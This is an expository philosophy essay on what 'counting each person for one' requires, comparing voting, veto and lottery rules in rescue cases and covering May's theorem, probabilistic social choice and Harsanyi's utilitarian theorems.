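# Counting each person for one: votes, vetoes and lotteries as readings of equal consideration

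## What does it mean to count each person for one?

Equal consideration is the requirement that no person's interests or claims matter less because of whose they are. Philosophers who agree on little else accept it. Utilitarians, who judge actions by how much happiness they produce, have long expressed it as "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". This formula doesn't specify how to count people. In an election, officials add up ballots, so two people outweigh one. In a committee that works by consensus, a single objection blocks a proposal however many members support it. In a raffle with one ticket each, everyone has the same chance of being drawn. Ethicists have argued for about fifty years over whether a commitment to equality favours one of these ways of counting, and much of the argument concerns a small imaginary emergency.

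### One rescue, counted by vote, veto and lottery

A rescuer can save either Al or both Bob and Cait, and anyone left behind will die. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, uses these characters first as voters choosing between a holiday in the Alps and one at the beach, and then as people in danger. All three want to live, none of them is the rescuer's child or friend, and the rescuer has promised nothing to anyone. Philosophers call this kind of choice a rescue case. They leave out personal ties because these would make the case a test of loyalty as well as counting. Most people think, for example, that a parent may save their own child before two strangers.

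Suppose the rescuer treats the three as voters. Al prefers that the rescuer save him, while Bob and Cait each prefer that the rescuer save the two of them. Each preference counts equally, so Bob and Cait outvote Al two to one, and the rescuer must save them.

If each person has a veto, one option beats the other only if everyone favours it. Al's opposition stops the rescue of Bob and Cait from winning, and opposition from either Bob or Cait stops the rescue of Al from winning. Neither option defeats the other, so the rescuer may do either. A veto here keeps an option from becoming compulsory but does not forbid it. If vetoes forbade options, the rescuer could save no one and all three would die. Muñoz also assumes two duties that both sides of the debate accept. The rescuer must save someone if doing so requires little sacrifice, and may not pick up Bob and leave Cait behind when there is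 room for both.

The rescuer could also hold a people lottery by writing each name on a slip of paper, drawing one, and saving that person's whole group. Everyone has the same chance of *deciding* who is saved, but not the same chance of surviving. Al survives one time in three, while Bob and Cait survive two times in three because each is also saved if the other's name is drawn. Tossing a coin between the two groups would give all three an even chance of surviving.

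None of these procedures favours anyone because of who they are, a property voting theorists call Anonymity. If Al and Bob change places, so that Bob is alone and Al is with Cait, the vote now requires the rescuer to save Al and Cait, the veto still leaves the rescuer free, and the lottery still gives the lone person one chance in three. But a rescuer who follows the vote never saves the lone person, one who respects the vetoes may do so every time, and one who draws a name does so in a third of cases.

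### From Bentham to Sidgwick

Writers usually credit the formula to Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the English jurist who gave utilitarianism its systematic form, but he seems never to have written it in the familiar words. Guidi, in *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one*, follows the Bentham scholar James Crimmins in finding only one passage that comes close. It is in the *Rationale of Judicial Evidence*, a treatise on proof in the courts. Muñoz gives the wording as "every individual in the country tells for one; no individual for more than one", where "tells" means "counts". John Stuart Mill, then about twenty, edited that book from Bentham's manuscripts and published it in 1827, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015). So Mill had worked on the passage, and the smoother version he later attributed to Bentham may be a memory of it.

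In *Security, Equality, Impartiality, and Bentham's Dictum*, Ben-David could not confirm that Bentham used Mill's wording either. Ben-David doubts that Bentham meant what Mill took him to mean, and reads Bentham's own version as part of a description of the limits of the principle of utility.

Bentham set out the underlying idea more fully in a French manuscript from the outbreak of the Revolution, which Guidi discusses at length. Bentham begins there from the axiom that everyone has an equal right to all the happiness of which their nature is capable. He rarely spoke of natural rights, and he at once restated the axiom without them. In this version, a benevolent observer with no personal stake in anyone in a group would be as pleased to add to one person's happiness as to add the same amount to another's, and would value a greater happiness more, in proportion to its size.

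In the same essay, Bentham wrote that if people's ability to judge what would make them happy matched their desire for happiness, the best form of government would be easy to choose, since it would simply give each individual a vote. He then discussed exceptions for minors, the insane and, with some hesitation, women. The link between counting people equally and giving them votes is thus about as old as the formula.

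The familiar wording, "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one", appears in Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861), where Mill calls it "Bentham's dictum". Mill thought the principle of utility was an empty form of words unless one person's happiness counts for exactly as much as another's when the two are equal in degree, with some allowance for differences in kind. He wrote that the dictum could stand under the principle as an "explanatory commentary". The philosopher Herbert Spencer had objected that utilitarians were relying on an unacknowledged prior principle, an equal right to happiness. Mill replied in a footnote that utilitarians suppose only that a given amount of happiness is equally desirable whoever has it, and that this is the principle of utility itself rather than an extra premise.

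Strictly, Mill counts amounts of happiness, and people enter the count as the places where those amounts occur. In the same footnote, which Ben-David reproduces, Mill adds that the truths of arithmetic apply to happiness as they do to other measurable quantities. On this reading, to count for one is to supply an entry in a sum, and two entries of the same size add up to twice as much as one. Someone who gives Al a veto can therefore accept the dictum while rejecting the footnote.

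Henry Sidgwick, whose *Methods of Ethics* first appeared in 1874, quoted the formula with small variations. One chapter has "everybody to count for one, and nobody for more than one", which adds an "and" to Mill's version, and another, as Ben-David transcribes it, begins "every man to count for one". These differences don't affect the meaning, but Sidgwick also used the formula in two different ways. In the earlier chapter he argues that the same total of happiness could be spread over the same number of people in many ways, and that maximising the total does not settle which distribution to choose. Utilitarians therefore need a further principle of distribution, and Sidgwick takes the formula to supply one of "pure equality". In the later chapter he is answering critics who thought the formula at odds with giving more help to one's family and friends than to strangers. There he treats it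 as clarifying the goal, in which each person's happiness is an equal part of the general happiness, and leaves open what conduct would best achieve that goal. Guidi finds this later account less clear-cut than the earlier one, which seems right.

Mill took the formula to be part of the principle of utility, while Sidgwick sometimes took it to be an addition. Neither was asking whether counting people equally might permit a rescuer to save the smaller group, so appealing to them does not settle what the rescuer owes Al, Bob and Cait.

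### Claims, impartiality and aggregation

A claim is a person's moral demand on someone who has to act. Al, Bob and Cait each have a claim that the rescuer save them, and their claims are equally strong because each person faces the same loss and has no special tie to the rescuer. Promises and family relationships can create further claims, so a rescue case leaves them out.

To be impartial is to judge without favouring anyone because of who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) follows the philosopher Bernard Gert in defining the idea largely by what must not influence a person's actions. A person is impartial toward a group in some respect if their actions in that respect do not depend on which members gain or lose. Someone can be impartial in this sense and still behave badly. The encyclopedia's example is a parent who tosses a coin to decide which of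 two sons, Bill or Phil, will inherit an heirloom, having already promised it to Phil several times. The toss favours neither son, but by using it the parent ignores a claim that only Phil has.

In the rescue case, too, someone can be impartial without giving people equal consideration. A rescuer who always steers left, whoever is there, is impartial between Al, Bob and Cait but has not thought about any of them. Equal consideration requires attending to each person's claim and giving similar claims equal attention.

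The vote and the veto differ over aggregation, which means combining the interests or claims of different people so that together they can outweigh those of someone else. The vote allows it. Bob's claim alone would only tie with Al's, but Bob's and Cait's together defeat it. The veto rules it out, since Al's objection is as strong against two people, or a thousand, as against one. The people lottery is harder to classify, because a larger group gets better odds but is never entitled to win. If only Al and Bob were in danger, Bob would have one chance in two, and when Cait joins him his chance rises to two in three. Someone who accepts aggregation here need not accept it everywhere. They can think that two lives outweigh one life and still deny that any number of headaches does.

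Equal consideration can require unequal shares of goods, though people often hear it as a demand for equal ones. As Guidi explains Bentham's principle, the thirstier person has priority and so gets more of the water. Bentham held that a more equal division of wealth would produce more happiness, but this conclusion relied on two further assumptions: that people have about the same capacity for happiness, and that extra wealth adds less happiness the more one already has. He also thought that redistribution makes owners afraid of further losses and less willing to work. In a passage that Ben-David quotes, he wrote that when equality conflicted with security of property, "equality should give way". The economist Francis Edgeworth later dropped the assumption of equal capacity for pleasure and argued, as a utilitarian, for an unequal distribution. He and Bentham could both say that they counted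 like amounts of happiness alike, but they differed over the facts about human beings, and so over who should get what.

Ronald Dworkin, the legal philosopher, drew a related distinction between equal treatment and treatment as an equal. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a judge who sentenced every accused person to a year in prison, guilty or innocent, would give them equal treatment but would not treat them as equals. In a rescue case, the only way to give Al, Bob and Cait the same outcome is to let all three die, which nobody in the debate recommends. Equality therefore has to lie in how the rescuer decides, and two well-known philosophers have claimed it for opposite sides.

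### Parfit and Taurek on equal concern

The modern argument starts from a case that Philippa Foot devised and Taurek (1977) took up in *Should the Numbers Count?* Someone owns a supply of a life-saving drug. One patient needs all of it to survive, and five others need a fifth each. Many people find it obvious that, special considerations apart, the owner should save the five. Taurek disagreed, holding that the number of people on each side is not in itself a reason to choose that side.

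Part of Taurek's case is an appeal to equality. In a line quoted by Muñoz, he wrote that a policy of saving the larger group would fail to "reflect an equal concern for the survival of each". He compared it to saving people in order of their IQ or social importance. Counting heads ignores IQ, but on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, the policy troubles Taurek because it leaves the lone person no chance of rescue. Al has as much to lose as Bob or Cait, yet a standing policy of saving the many rules out his rescue before the rescuer arrives. Taurek said he would toss a coin if equal concern were his only motive.

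Parfit replied a year later in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978). He agreed that the one patient would lose as much as any of the five, but said that the five together would lose more. He too appealed to equality, arguing that we save the larger number because we give equal weight to saving each person: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." On this view, Al's, Bob's and Cait's lives have equal weight, so saving Bob and Cait counts for more than saving Al.

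Parfit and Taurek both start from equal concern for each person but draw opposing conclusions. If giving each life equal weight obliges the rescuer to save Bob and Cait, a policy of saving them can hardly violate equal concern. At most one of their arguments can succeed, and Muñoz thinks neither does.

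## Which decision rules treat everyone alike?

Taurek and Parfit both appealed to equal concern, but neither defined it precisely enough to show that the other had violated it. Social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision, has a more exact test. Muñoz introduces it with the holiday example, in which Al prefers the Alps and Bob and Cait prefer the beach. We list the three preferences with a name beside each, then swap Al's name with Bob's and change nothing else.

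| Preference | Who holds it | Who holds it after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Alps over beach | Al | Bob |
| Beach over Alps | Bob | Al |
| Beach over Alps | Cait | Cait |

A rule satisfies Anonymity if swapping preferences between people never changes the outcome. Majority rule, under which the option that more people favour wins, satisfies it. If two of three people want the beach and one of them swaps preferences with the third, two people still want the beach, so it still wins.

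### What Anonymity excludes

Suppose the friends agree to do whatever Al wants. They go to the Alps before the swap and to the beach after it, although the vote is two to one for the beach in both cases. Social choice theorists call someone in Al's position a dictator. A rule that depends only on what Bob and Cait want also fails, because they agree on the beach before the swap and disagree after it. Majority rule with an extra vote for Al fails too, because it gives a two-to-two tie before the swap and a three-to-one win for the beach after it.

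Repeated swaps can rearrange preferences among the members of a group in any way. An anonymous rule can therefore depend only on how many people hold each preference, as Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues observe in *Equitable Voting Rules* (2018). This requirement is weak in one respect, because even the rule "always go to the beach" meets it, despite ignoring the preferences of all three friends.

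Anonymity is quite strict in another respect. Bartholdi and colleagues describe nine voters in three counties, with voters 1 to 3 in the first, 4 to 6 in the second and 7 to 9 in the third. Each county elects a representative by majority, and the representatives then vote between two policies. Voters 1 to 5 support policy A and voters 6 to 9 support policy B, so A wins with the support of the first two counties. If voters 5 and 9 exchange votes, B wins with the support of the second and third counties, though A still has five supporters to B's four. The system therefore fails Anonymity, yet no voter has a privileged position. Any voter could trade places with any other without changing any result, provided that their county neighbours moved with them where necessary.

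Bartholdi and colleagues call a rule equitable if all voters have the same role in this looser sense. Some equitable rules give small groups a lot of power. One arranges the voters in a circle and adopts the choice with the longest unbroken run of identical votes, so among 10,000 voters, 199 in the right places can defeat the other 9,801. Anonymity may therefore be stricter than equality between voters requires. But a rescue has no counties or seating plans to take into account, so anonymity seems the right test there.

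### May's theorem

The best-known result about Anonymity comes from the mathematician Kenneth May. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proposed the name and added that "a more usual label is equality". The paper deals with choices between two options and sets four conditions:

- The rule always gives a verdict, whatever people prefer, though the verdict may be a tie.
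- The rule satisfies Anonymity.
- The rule is neutral between the options, so that if everyone reversed their preference, the verdict would reverse too.
- The rule satisfies Responsiveness. If an option is winning or tied, and one person moves towards it while everyone else stays put, that option wins outright.

May proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) sketches a short proof that works for the three friends. If a rule meets the four conditions but does not choose the beach when the vote is two to one in its favour, the Alps must win or tie. If Cait then switches to the Alps, they lead two to one, so by Responsiveness they must win outright. But this tally is the earlier one with the options exchanged, so by Anonymity and neutrality the beach must now do as well as the Alps did before, and win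 or tie. This contradicts the Alps winning outright, so the rule must choose the beach in the original vote. When a larger group splits evenly, reversing everyone's preference leaves the tally unchanged, so the result must be a tie.

None of the four conditions is redundant, as May showed in a follow-up note in 1953. For each condition, Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, gives a rule that breaks only that one. Majority rule with a double vote for one person breaks only anonymity. A rule that requires a two-thirds majority for one particular option breaks only neutrality. Unanimity rule, under which an option beats another only if everyone favours it, breaks only responsiveness.

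The theorem therefore gives a reason to adopt majority rule only to someone who accepts all four conditions, and Anonymity matters less to the result than its association with equality might suggest. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that majority rule remains the only candidate even if Anonymity is replaced by a much weaker condition, which requires that for any six voters and any other six, some reshuffling of the electorate puts the first group in the second group's places without changing any result. Taurek's defenders have most reason to question Responsiveness, and whether equality requires it is a separate dispute.

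*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives a variant for an odd number of voters and a rule that must always name a single winner. It replaces Responsiveness with the milder condition that a winning option must not lose because it gains a supporter. Majority rule is still the only anonymous and neutral rule that meets these conditions. So if a group of three wants a different rule that is anonymous and neutral and never penalises support, the rule must either declare some ties or leave something to chance.

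### How much room chance leaves

May considered only rules in which the votes fully determine the outcome. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, objects that May gave no explicit reason for this restriction. The restriction excludes lottery voting, in which everyone votes and one randomly drawn ballot decides. Every voter has the same chance of deciding, and neither option has a built-in advantage. An extra vote for an option always improves its chances, though it may not guarantee a win.

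Suppose that n people each prefer X or Y and that k of them prefer X. A rule that uses chance gives X some probability of winning. If the rule is anonymous, this probability depends only on how many people prefer X, not on which people they are, so it can be written p(k).

Now let everyone change sides. The number who prefer X is n − k, so X wins with probability p(n − k). A neutral rule must give X the chance that Y had before, which was 1 − p(k). It follows that

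p(k) = 1 − p(n − k).

When opinion divides evenly, k equals n − k, so each option must have a probability of one half. Most people would add that a unanimous group should get what it wants without a coin toss, so p(n) = 1 and, by neutrality, p(0) = 0.

For the three friends, these requirements leave open only the probability q that Al gets the Alps; Bob and Cait get the beach with probability 1 − q. Majority rule sets q at 0, lottery voting at 1/3, and a coin toss at 1/2. Setting q at 1/4 would also satisfy the requirements, as would setting it at 1, which means the minority always wins. If we also require that extra support never reduce an option's chance, q can be anything from 0 to 1/2. A group of a hundred has 49 such probabilities to set.

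Foot's drug case involves six people, with one patient on one side and five on the other. If X and Y are any two options for a group of six, the three rules give X the following probabilities.

| Number who favour X | Majority rule, with a coin toss for ties | Coin toss whenever people disagree | Lottery voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
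| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If each of the six patients votes to be saved, the five are certain to get the drug under majority rule, have an even chance under a coin toss, and have a five-in-six chance under lottery voting. All three rules satisfy anonymity, neutrality and respect for unanimity.

The rules differ in how much each additional supporter raises X's chance. Under majority rule, the third supporter raises it from 0 to 1/2 and the fourth raises it to 1, while the others make no difference. With the coin, the first and sixth supporters each add 1/2 and the four in between add nothing. Lottery voting is the only rule that gives every additional supporter the same effect. The probability has to rise from 0 to 1 in n steps, so equal steps must be 1/n each, which gives p(k) = k/n.

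Under majority rule, a vote's effect depends on how many others are already on that side, but anyone who happens to be the fourth supporter has the same effect. This anonymity already makes a vote worth the same whoever casts it. Equal steps also make it worth the same in every situation, and it is at least unclear why counting each person for one, which concerns equality between people, should require that.

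In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) note that infinitely many reasonable and fair rules exist for two options once a rule may use chance. They describe two natural extremes: majority rule and the proportional lottery, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Their framework requires an option's chance to approach certainty as its support approaches unanimity. This excludes the coin toss, under which the chance stays at one half until the last dissenter gives way and then jumps to certainty.

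They also found a way back to majority rule by considering what happens when another option is added. Suppose the friends hear of a second beach. Al still prefers the Alps but likes the first beach better than the second. Bob likes the first beach best, Cait likes the second best, and both prefer either beach to the Alps. Lottery voting gives the first beach a 2/3 chance when the choice is only between the beaches, and gives the beach a 2/3 chance when the choice is between the Alps and one beach. Brandl and colleagues adopt composition-consistency, a condition that Laffond and colleagues introduced in 1996. It requires a rule to multiply these chances, so the first beach should have 2/3 of 2/3, or 4/9, and the second should have 2/9. Lottery voting instead gives each beach 1/3, because Al votes for the Alps and Al's preference between the beaches has no effect.

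They pair this condition with another, that if two separate groups would each accept a given lottery, the merged group should accept it too. Any rule in their framework that satisfies both conditions must agree with majority rule when there are only two options. Both conditions require decisions to be consistent with one another, and someone could reject them without thinking that anyone matters less than anyone else.

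### Rules that declare more ties

Under unanimity rule, X wins if everyone favours X, Y wins if everyone favours Y, and otherwise the result is a tie. The rule satisfies Anonymity because a single objection prevents a win no matter who makes it. It isn't in the table because it gives no probabilities.

A two-thirds rule can also be anonymous, and it has two forms. In the one-sided form, one option needs two thirds of the votes and the other wins by default, as when a constitution stays as it is unless enough people vote to amend it. This form is not neutral, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that such a bias may be justified, for instance by the presumption of innocence in a jury trial. In the symmetrical form, either option needs two thirds of the votes to win, and otherwise they tie. This form is neutral but fails Responsiveness. In Muñoz's example,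 two people vote for X and three for Y, which is a tie. If one person moves from Y to X, the vote is three to two and still a tie. If two people move, X wins by four to one.

Under the symmetrical rule, Bob and Cait win against Al if the threshold is "at least two thirds", since they are exactly two thirds of the group, but only tie with him if it is "more than two thirds". The five patients in the drug case win under either threshold. Muñoz compares the rule to moderate versions of Taurek's view, on which numbers matter only when the difference between the groups is large enough.

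A tie leaves open what happens next. If the friends toss a coin after every tie, unanimity rule produces the same probabilities as the coin-toss column in the table. If they instead let the most stubborn person have their way, the verdict of a tie will still have been anonymous. This matters when the rule is a moral one. A principle that permits either rescue can be perfectly impartial even when the rescuer picks Al out of prejudice against Bob, because anonymity applies to the principle and not to the rescuer's reasons.

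### From votes to rescues

Muñoz applies these results to ethics by treating the people in danger as the voters. Their preferences about who survives are the votes, and the verdict is what the rescuer must or may do. Parfit's principle of saving the larger number then corresponds to majority rule. Taurek's view corresponds to unanimity rule, and a tie means the rescuer may save either group. Saunders makes the comparison in the other direction, from rescues to elections. In both cases someone can satisfy only one of two groups, and most people agree that a coin toss would be fair if the groups were the same size. The people lottery corresponds to lottery voting, with each person's ballot marked for their own group.

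Muñoz uses the comparison to argue that Parfit's principle treats people as equals. Majority rule is anonymous, anonymous voting rules treat voters as equals, and a moral principle that works like such a rule treats the people it affects as equals. The same argument works for Taurek, with unanimity rule in place of majority rule. So neither side can accuse the other of counting some people for more than others.

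A rule can be anonymous without giving voters' preferences equal consideration. "Always go to the beach" is anonymous, but it ignores what all the friends prefer. This doesn't undermine the comparison between Parfit and Taurek, because both of the corresponding rules depend on everyone's preferences. Each person adds to the count under majority rule, and each can stop an option from winning under unanimity rule. Muñoz also considers the complaint that majority rule gives too little power to people who are repeatedly outvoted. That complaint may have force in politics, but it doesn't apply to a single rescue, where there is no permanent minority.

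The analogy holds only under certain conditions, which Muñoz sets out for majority rule. One is that everyone in danger has the same amount at stake. If Al will die without help while Bob and Cait have headaches, majority rule favours curing the headaches, and Parfit certainly did not think that the rescuer should do that. A rule could instead give more weight to people with more to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the way to maximise total benefit is to weight each vote in proportion to the voter's stake. Such a rule need not favour anyone because of who they are. If Al and Bob exchanged stakes as well as preferences, the verdict would stay the same. But this rule is not simple majority rule, and May's theorem does not support it.

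The rescuer must also have no special obligations to anyone involved, since Parfit, like most people, did not think parents have to save two strangers rather than their own child.

Finally, for a vote to match a count of lives, each person must prefer what is best for themselves. Suppose Bob would rather the rescuer save Al, perhaps because Al has young children. The vote is now two to one for saving Al. A principle that counts lives still favours saving Bob and Cait, unless Bob's wish cancels his claim to be rescued. In the standard rescue case each person wants to live, so counting preferences and counting lives give the same answer.

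## Does giving everyone's interests equal weight mean adding them up?

Simple majority rule would cure Bob's and Cait's headaches rather than save Al's life. Utilitarians avoid this by weighting each person's interests by their size. Nagel, in *The Justification of Equality*, describes utilitarianism as a kind of majority rule in which the winner is "a majority of interests suitably weighted for intensity". Al's interest in staying alive is much larger than Bob and Cait's interest in losing their headaches, so utilitarians would save him.

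The same arithmetic can go against Al. If his death is as bad as ten thousand headaches, it is less bad than ten thousand and one. As Nagel points out, other people's claims can completely outvote an individual's, even though that claim counts in full.

In *All Animals Are Equal*, the philosopher Peter Singer states the requirement of equality without mentioning addition. He takes Bentham's formula to mean that the interests of every being an action affects should have the same weight as any other being's like interests. The principle covers animals as well as people and permits different treatment where interests differ. A summary by Oxford University Press adds that Singer gives priority to relieving the greater suffering when interests conflict. With one sufferer on each side, this only requires comparing two amounts. Like Bentham's formula, the principle does not by itself require adding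 Bob's interest in living to Cait's, since a rescuer could give each interest equal weight and compare them one pair at a time.

Bentham told his readers to add up an act's good and bad effects on each person. But Greaves observes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham never argued for adding in particular. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) write in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that Mill and Sidgwick also took adding for granted.

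### One choice, three impartial answers

Suppose one policy would leave Al and Bob at a welfare level of 9 each and Cait at 0, while another would leave all three at 5. Assume for now that these numbers measure how well each person's life goes, on the same scale for everyone.

| Way of ranking outcomes | (9, 9, 0) | (5, 5, 5) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 18 | 15 | (9, 9, 0) |
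| Sum of the square roots of welfare | 6 | about 6.7 | (5, 5, 5) |
| Welfare of the worst-off person | 0 | 5 | (5, 5, 5) |

If two outcomes tie in the last row, they are ranked by the welfare of the next worst-off person, and so on. Every score stays the same if Al and Cait trade places, so all three rankings satisfy Outcome Anonymity, the condition that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Utilitarians therefore can't reject the other two rankings for favouring anyone in particular.

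They might still object that the square roots give unequal weight to like interests. Raising Cait from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the sum of square roots, while raising Al from 8 to 9 adds only about 0.17, though each gains one unit of welfare. Prioritarians, who think that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, can answer that Al's gain would get the larger figure if Al were the one at 0, so the extra weight goes to a position that anyone could occupy. The dispute is therefore over when two interests are alike. Utilitarians consider only the size of the gain, while prioritarians also consider how badly off the person would otherwise be. The wording of Singer's principle fits either view.

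### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi supplied the argument that the older utilitarians lacked. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived a sum from premises that do not mention adding one person's good to another's. They concern prospects, which are chances of various outcomes. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version, the premises are:

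- The ranking of prospects as better or worse for each person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The ranking of prospects as better or worse overall satisfies them as well.
- The Pareto principle holds for prospects. One that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Expected utility theory has four axioms. Completeness requires that any two prospects be comparable. Transitivity requires that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Independence requires that adding the same chance of a third prospect to two others not change which of them is better. Continuity requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X with a small enough risk of Z is still better than Y, and Y is still better than Z with a small enough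 chance of X. When a ranking meets these conditions, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the better prospect always has the higher expected utility, which is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem with an example about fruit. Suppose bananas are the best fruit for both Bob and Cait, with utility 1 on each person's scale, and coconuts are the worst, with utility 0. An apple is as good for Bob as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, so its utility for him is 0.6. A strawberry has a utility of 0.5 for Cait. The overall scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. We want to find x, the overall utility of giving Bob an apple and Cait a strawberry.

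1. Compare two coin tosses. In the matched toss, heads gives Bob an apple and Cait a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the split toss, heads gives Bob an apple and Cait a coconut, and tails gives Bob a coconut and Cait a strawberry. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good.
2. Let B be the overall utility of a banana for Bob and a coconut for Cait. Giving Bob an apple and Cait a coconut is as good for each of them as a 60% chance of that outcome and a 40% chance of two coconuts. By the Pareto principle, its overall utility is 0.6B. Similarly, if C is the overall utility of a coconut for Bob and a banana for Cait, then a coconut for Bob and a strawberry for Cait has utility 0.5C.
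3. The matched toss has an expected utility of x/2, and the split toss has (0.6B + 0.5C)/2. Since they are equally good,

x = 0.6B + 0.5C.

The overall utility is thus a weighted sum of Bob's and Cait's utilities, with weights B and C. The same reasoning works for other fruit and larger groups.

An egalitarian has reason to object to the first step. The matched toss leaves Bob and Cait both with a fruit they like or both with a coconut, while the split toss always leaves one of them with a coconut and the other with something better. Under the Pareto principle this difference is irrelevant, because each person's chances are the same in both tosses. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of the principle lead only to small departures from a weighted sum, so someone who cares about equality in the final result will have to reject the principle outright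 rather than weaken it slightly.

Harsanyi assumed that people agree about probabilities. When they don't, the Pareto principle faces a different difficulty. The following example uses figures from Mongin and Pivato's *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (2018). A project will bring Al 20 units and cost Bob 10 if it rains, and the reverse if it stays dry. Al puts the chance of rain at 60% and Bob puts it at 40%. Each expects to gain 8, so the principle favours the project, but they agree on it only because their forecasts differ. Mongin and Pivato show that if two people differ in both their values and their probabilities, but rank at least one pair of prospects the same way, no overall ranking can satisfy all the premises.

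### Where the equal weights come from

Giving both people bananas has an overall utility of 1, so the weights B and C must add up to 1. Nothing else in the premises fixes them, so B could be 0.9 and C 0.1. If getting a banana instead of a coconut benefits Cait as much as it benefits Bob, these weights count Bob's interest nine times as heavily as Cait's.

Mongin and Pivato note that Harsanyi acknowledged this gap in 1955 and accepted that different observers might weight people differently. He later proposed choosing utility scales that make the weights equal. This is always possible because the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary, but for the same reason it doesn't show that people count equally. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) similarly argues that the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the size of the utility numbers has its own meaning.

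Outcome Anonymity closes the gap, provided that we can compare one person's level of welfare with another's. Let u(Bob, 9) be what Bob adds to the overall sum when his welfare is 9. By Outcome Anonymity, Bob at 9 with Cait at 0 is as good as Bob at 0 with Cait at 9, so

u(Bob, 9) + u(Cait, 0) = u(Bob, 0) + u(Cait, 9).

Rearranging this gives

u(Bob, 9) − u(Bob, 0) = u(Cait, 9) − u(Cait, 0).

A rise from 0 to 9 therefore adds as much to the sum for Cait as for Bob. The same holds for any two levels, so we can use a single function u for everyone and rank outcomes by u(Al's welfare) + u(Bob's welfare) + u(Cait's welfare). The sum follows from the other premises, and symmetry makes its weights equal.

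### What rules out the rival rankings

Total welfare fits this formula if u leaves each welfare level unchanged. The sum of square roots also fits, with u as the square root. So Harsanyi's premises, even with Outcome Anonymity added, do not determine whether (9, 9, 0) is better than (5, 5, 5).

They do exclude absolute priority to the worst off, because it breaks continuity. Suppose Al has slightly more than 5 and the others have 6 in one outcome, while Al has exactly 5 and the others have 9 in a second. Absolute priority favours the first outcome however slightly Al's share exceeds 5, but switches to the second if he has exactly 5 in both. Continuity forbids this jump. Ethically, this means that a large enough loss to the better off can outweigh a small enough gain to the worst off. Many people would accept that, but it is a separate requirement from impartiality.

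Harsanyi also endorsed Marcus Fleming's 1952 argument, which uses no probabilities. It relies on separability, the condition that if two outcomes differ only in their effects on two people, which is better does not depend on how anyone else is doing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain how this leads to a sum. They take a small gain for Al as the unit and divide Bob's and Cait's welfare into steps, each as good as that gain. They then use Bob's first step to divide the rest of Al's welfare in the same way. Separability ensures that a step is worth the same whatever is happening to the third person, so we can exchange steps between people until one person has them all, and then compare outcomes by counting steps. The argument requires at least three people and a complete, transitive and continuous ranking.

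A ranking can be symmetric and continuous without being separable. One example ranks outcomes by the total minus half the gap between the best-off and worst-off people. When Cait is at 4, putting Al and Bob both at 4 ranks above putting them at 3 and 6, by 12 to 11.5. When Cait is at 10, 3 and 6 ranks higher, by 15.5 to 15. This reversal is sensible to someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself, because Cait's position affects how unequal the group is. Requiring separability therefore rules out a view that is impartial between people.

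### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had sketched another argument in 1953. Imagine an observer who has to rank outcomes without knowing who they will turn out to be, and who gives themselves an equal chance of being each person. They will have that person's tastes as well as that person's life. Suppose that the observer satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory and, when certain of being a particular person, ranks prospects as that person does. The observer will then rank outcomes by the average

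(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n,

where each U is one person's utility. For a fixed population, the average gives the same ranking as the total. If utility is simply welfare, (9, 9, 0) has an average of 6 and (5, 5, 5) has an average of 5, so the observer chooses (9, 9, 0).

Here the equal weights come from the equal chances. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi as saying that this result needs no "additional ethical postulates". But Mongin and Pivato point out that the equal chances depend on a principle that assigns the same probability to each possibility when we have no information to tell them apart. Without that principle, observers who assign different probabilities will weight people differently. We could instead insist on equal chances because people ought to count equally, but that would make equality a premise, and the point of imagining the observer was to use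 as few ethical premises as possible.

The averaging comes from expected utility theory, which leaves open how cautious the observer should be. An observer whose utility is the square root of welfare has an expected utility of 2 from (9, 9, 0) and about 2.2 from (5, 5, 5), and so prefers the equal outcome.

The political philosopher John Rawls designed a similar thought experiment. His choosers also don't know who they will be, but Rawls did not let them assume an equal chance of being each person. He argued that they would then choose principles that favour the worst off. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, replied that always protecting the worst-off position leads to absurd decisions. According to *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), Harsanyi's procedure treats people equally in advance but does not guard against extreme inequality afterwards,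 while Rawls's guards against extreme deprivation.

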